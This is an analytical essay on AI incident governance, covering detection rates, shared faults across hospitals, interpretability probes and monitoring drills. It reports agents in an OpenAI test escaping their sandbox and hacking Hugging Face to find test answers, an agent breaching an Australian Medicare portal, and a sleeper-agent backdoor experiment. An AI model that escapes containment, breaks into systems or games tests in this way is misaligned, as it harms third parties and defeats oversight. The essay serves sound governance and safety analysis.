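In six of the eight cases, the missing condition was independent checks or monitoring. The other conditions are no less important, because a responsible party, an appeals process and a revocation trigger mostly matter after somebody has found a fault, as researchers did with Epic's first sepsis model.

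The table can't show how often the six conditions catch failures, because it includes only problems that somebody eventually noticed and wrote about. Suppose monitors stop 950 of 1,000 faults before they hurt anyone, and newspapers report the other 50. A researcher who studied only the newspaper reports would conclude that monitors catch nothing, when they caught 95%.

The last column is also too generous, because once we know how a system failed, we can easily describe a test that would have caught it, such as the sycophancy test that OpenAI lacked.

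### How people discover AI failures

*Evaluation Blindness* (Bajaj, 2026) classifies 50 incidents by how they came to light. Of these, 36 come from public records such as court documents and company postmortems, and the other 14 are composites that Bajaj constructed. In 19 of the 36 public incidents (53%), no alert went off, and people found the problem only through an audit, a complaint or a manual review, usually weeks or months later.

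Bajaj works alone and selected the 36 incidents, and one of the six classes of failure is undetected by definition. Even if the incidents were a random sample, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 37% to 68%. A more useful finding is that in three of the classes, including model drift, most failures were detectable in principle, but nobody had installed a suitable monitor. This supports requiring monitoring for at least those kinds of failure.

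Companies' internal records include faults that automated monitors catch before the public notices, so they can show a larger share of incidents detected by monitors than public reports do. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) cites a study of incidents in generative AI cloud services in which people reported 38.3% of the incidents, which leaves about 62% for automated monitors. Many cloud faults, such as outages, are also easier for software to detect than a wrong drug dose.

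*Who is Responsible When AI Fails?* (2025) examined 202 privacy and ethics incidents from 2023 and 2024 and recorded who first made each one public. Victims and other members of the public were the largest group, and few disclosures came from developers or from the organisations using the systems. But whoever disclosed an incident may not have been the first to notice it, and such a study leaves out faults that developers find and fix without making them public.

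For the same reason, nobody can calculate a detection rate from public data. The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* explains that the monitor finds incidents by scanning news articles. Developers could compile much fuller records of their own systems, but *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) points out that they have little incentive to share them. AI also has no widely used system for recording near misses. A regulator that wanted a detection rate would have to obtain developers' internal records, including those of faults that monitors caught in time.

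### Harm before deployment

Approving each deployment does not prevent harm that occurs before deployment. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its agents could find and exploit security flaws. The agents left their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to look for the answers to the test. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, obtained credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories.

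Hugging Face detected the intrusion, stopped it and announced it. The following week, on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that its models were responsible and said that its own security team had also noticed unusual activity. According to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), OpenAI found out it was responsible when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already done so.

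Two models took part. The main one was a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release, so a regime that reviews only deployments would never have examined it. OpenAI had also turned off safeguards that its released models have, to measure the models' full ability, which made the system under test more dangerous than any a hospital could buy.

Axios reports that Anthropic and Meta said in the following weeks that their models had also broken into real systems during pre-release tests. According to bzh.life's *ШІ-агент OpenAI зламав урядовий сайт Австралії*, a Ukrainian news report, Google's Gemini reached three companies' systems during a test in May 2026.

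A regime could cover such cases by treating a dangerous test as a deployment. The developer would count as the deployer, and the people affected would include anyone whose computers the agents might reach. In OpenAI's case, a revocation trigger would probably have helped most. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, but on-call staff decided that the test could continue. An internal team had already seen agents using the internet without permission about a month earlier. A rule that automatically stopped the test after any unauthorised internet access might have ended it about six weeks before the break-in. The rule would also interrupt some harmless tests, but a developer could easily have thought of it beforehand, unlike a sycophancy test.

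To its credit, OpenAI published these missed warnings itself. It also asked two outside organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to analyse the incident. But Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company asked them to examine only 7 to 13 July, which excluded the decision on 27 June. An independent investigator should be able to choose which period to examine, as well as the method.

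Some of the causes may lie in training. Axios reports that OpenAI's training had sometimes rewarded models for reaching a goal by unintended means. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* describes METR's proposal that investigators determine whether particular training runs reinforced the misbehaviour and whether the developer's planned fixes address the cause. A hospital checking its own assistant could not answer either question.

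### Eighty-four days in Australia

Hugging Face caught its intruder during the attack, but the Australian government took much longer to learn that an OpenAI agent had entered one of its systems. On 18 June 2026, an agent researching public medical spending got past the access controls of a portal for statistics on Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that the agent obtained aggregate statistics and internal file names. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records, and the deputy prime minister called the impact relatively minor.

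OpenAI discovered the access in a review it began after the July attack. According to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Agent Hacked Australian Medicare Portal, Says Report*, the company told the government on 10 September, 84 days after the access, by emailing a public mailbox. Services Australia, which runs the portal, informed the national cyber security centre five days later, and the public learned of it on 24 September. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that an official investigation would also ask why the government's own systems had not detected the access. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that emails and texts later revealed delays in Canberra as well.

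The 84 days included both the time taken to discover the access and the time taken to report it. Better monitoring of the agent would shorten only the time to discovery. Faster reporting needs a deadline for telling the victim, which none of the six properties clearly requires. Contestability gives rights to people affected by a decision, but the portal's operator was neither a user of the agent nor the subject of a decision. EU data-protection law normally gives organisations 72 hours to notify a regulator after discovering a breach of personal data. A similar deadline could apply whenever an agent enters somebody else's system, whether or not the agent accesses personal data.

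### One fault in a thousand hospitals

A regime that examines deployments one by one can also miss a shared fault. Suppose 1,000 hospitals use assistants built on the same model, and the model gives a dangerous answer to one question in 20,000. A hospital that tests its assistant on 3,000 questions has an 86% chance of seeing no dangerous answers. If its staff then ask 10,000 questions a year, they will get a dangerous answer about once every two years and may well dismiss it as a one-off. Together, the 1,000 hospitals will get about 500 dangerous answers a year.

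A shared register of incidents would make the pattern much easier to see. It would receive about ten reports a week if staff noticed and reported every case, and about two a month if they reported one in twenty. A regulator could match these reports against the register of model versions described earlier to see which ones concern the same model.

Shared faults also make failures happen together. If each assistant has an independent 1% chance of a serious breakdown in a given year, about ten of the 1,000 hospitals will have one that year, usually on different days. If the breakdown instead comes from the shared model, most years have no breakdowns, but about once a century all 1,000 assistants fail at once. The average number of breakdowns is the same in both cases, and an approval file for a single hospital would look identical. But hospitals often cope with a local failure by borrowing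 staff or sending patients elsewhere, which they can't do if their neighbours have the same problem.

For years, people mistook a shared fault in Horizon, the British Post Office's accounting system, for separate problems at individual branches. From 1999, Horizon reported false shortfalls that looked like local theft or carelessness, and these led to the wrongful prosecution of more than 700 people who ran branches. Bajaj notes that auditors checked the accounts but treated Horizon's own output as the truth. Bajaj counts this as an AI failure, although Horizon was ordinary software. An AI product used in thousands of places could go wrong in the same way.

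The shared fault may even lie in the tools developers use to train models. Bajaj describes a one-line error in TRL, a widely used open-source library for training language models. The error made the library calculate training updates incorrectly, but the usual measures of progress looked normal. A contributor found it by comparing the code with a published specification. An evaluator testing a finished product would have had little reason to check the training library.

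Kalkar and colleagues point out that verification can cover a model before release, a product built on it, a deployment, or the system once it is in use. Hospitals could therefore share reviews of a model or of a product built on it. But if 1,000 hospitals rely on one review of a model, any fault it misses reaches all of them, so several teams with different blind spots should conduct it.

### Objectives that behaviour does not reveal

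A model could also pass every test because its harmful behaviour appears only under conditions the tests omit. In a 2024 experiment that Konrad and colleagues cite, Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave 2024. Later safety training did not reliably remove the behaviour. The experiment shows that a developer can create such a model deliberately, but it does not show that one has arisen by accident.

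An evaluator who used only prompts from 2023 would have found nothing, however many tests they ran. Random testing does little better if the trigger is rare. If a model misbehaves on one task in a million, 3,000 tests have a 0.3% chance of revealing it, but over ten million tasks a year the model would misbehave about ten times. Monitoring might catch one of those cases, but only after the model had acted.

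The best argument for requiring inspection of a model's internals is that two models can behave identically in every test even though their internal calculations differ. Konrad and colleagues accept that inspection is plausibly the most direct way to detect a deceptive objective, but they reject it as a general condition of approval because understanding a model doesn't guarantee control over it. Their evidence is a 53-point gap in a clinical study by Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026), *Interpretability without actionability*.

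### The 53-point gap

Basu and colleagues gave 400 short patient cases to two small language models and asked which patients needed urgent attention. Doctors had judged 144 of the cases hazardous. One model, Qwen 2.5 7B, flagged 65 of those 144 (45.1%) in its answers. The researchers then trained a simple classifier, called a probe, on the model's internal activity to separate hazardous cases from harmless ones. The probe had an AUC of 98.2%, which leaves a gap of 53.1 percentage points between the two figures.

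If the information was present inside the model, the researchers might be able to make the model use it. They tried four methods, one on Steerling-8B and three on Qwen. The table gives the strongest setting for the last two methods.

| Method | Missed hazards corrected | Correct warnings lost |
|---|---|---|
| Adjust medical concepts built into Steerling-8B | 17 of 85 | 25 of 47 |
| Strengthen internal features associated with hazards | 0 of 79 | 0 of 65 |
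| Push Qwen's internal state at layer 22 towards its average for hazards it had caught | 16 of 79 | 5 of 65 |
| Do the same at layer 23, with more force | 19 of 79 | 4 of 65 |

The first method did no better than adjusting concepts at random. The last one caught a net 15 more hazards but left 60 of the original 79 misses uncorrected. This is good evidence that finding useful information inside these models was much easier than correcting their answers.

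The 53-point figure is less reliable. It subtracts the share of hazards that the model's answers flagged, 45.1%, from the probe's AUC, which measures how well the probe ranks cases, so the difference has no clear meaning. A fairer comparison would match the probe's false-alarm rate to the model's, 15.6%, and then count the hazards each caught. The software that read Qwen's answers also missed warnings in the third person, such as advice to contact the patient's doctor. With a better reader, the share of hazards flagged rose to 72.9%, which would reduce the gap to about 25 points by the paper's own method.

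The probe's AUC may also overstate how well it detects hazards. Doctors wrote half of the cases, and the other half were real messages from patients. The doctors' half contained 132 of the 144 hazards but only 68 of the 256 harmless cases, so a classifier that only separated the two halves would have an AUC of about 0.83. The probe did much better than that, but part of its success could come from recognising the style of the cases rather than the danger to the patient.

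Even if the gap were exactly 53 points, it would be a weak argument against inspecting models for hidden objectives. The study tested whether researchers could correct a model's mistakes, but a regulator who finds a dangerous objective can refuse approval without correcting the model. For that purpose, the high AUC is encouraging. Basu and colleagues suggest using such a probe as an independent monitor that refers doubtful cases to a person.

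The study does not show that inspection would find a hidden objective, either. Qwen's misses were ordinary errors, and the probe learned from cases that doctors had already labelled. Nobody can label examples of an unknown objective. An inspector who finds nothing may have looked in the wrong place, so a clean result could give false reassurance. This is a better argument against making inspection a universal requirement.

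Evaluators can measure how far to trust a clean result by planting objectives in copies of a model and counting how many the inspectors find without being told what to look for. Planted objectives may be easier to find than accidental ones, so the share found would probably be an upper limit on the share of accidental objectives that inspectors would catch. The test also requires access to the model's weights. For agents that can take serious actions without supervision, it would make sense to require developers to give independent inspectors this access and to publish the share of planted objectives found. A sepsis alert made of decision trees gives no comparable reason to worry about hidden objectives, and its regulator would learn more by counting the cases it misses.

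### On paper and in practice

OpenAI's test had an isolated environment, a monitoring tool and on-call staff who could stop the test. An assessor who read a description of these arrangements could reasonably have marked approved scope, monitoring and revocation as present. But the agents got out of the environment, and nobody stopped the test even though the monitoring tool worked on 27 June.

A test warning like the one suggested earlier would show whether staff act, but only if they don't know it is staged and the warning is ambiguous, because almost anybody will stop a test when warned that agents are attacking another company. It would take 29 such drills without a mistake to rule out a failure rate above about 10%. Few organisations will run that many, so the assessor should also examine the real alerts from the past year. If 200 alerts led to no stops, the tool may be raising too many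 false alarms, or staff may never use their power to stop a test. Reading the investigation notes for a random sample of those alerts would help show which.
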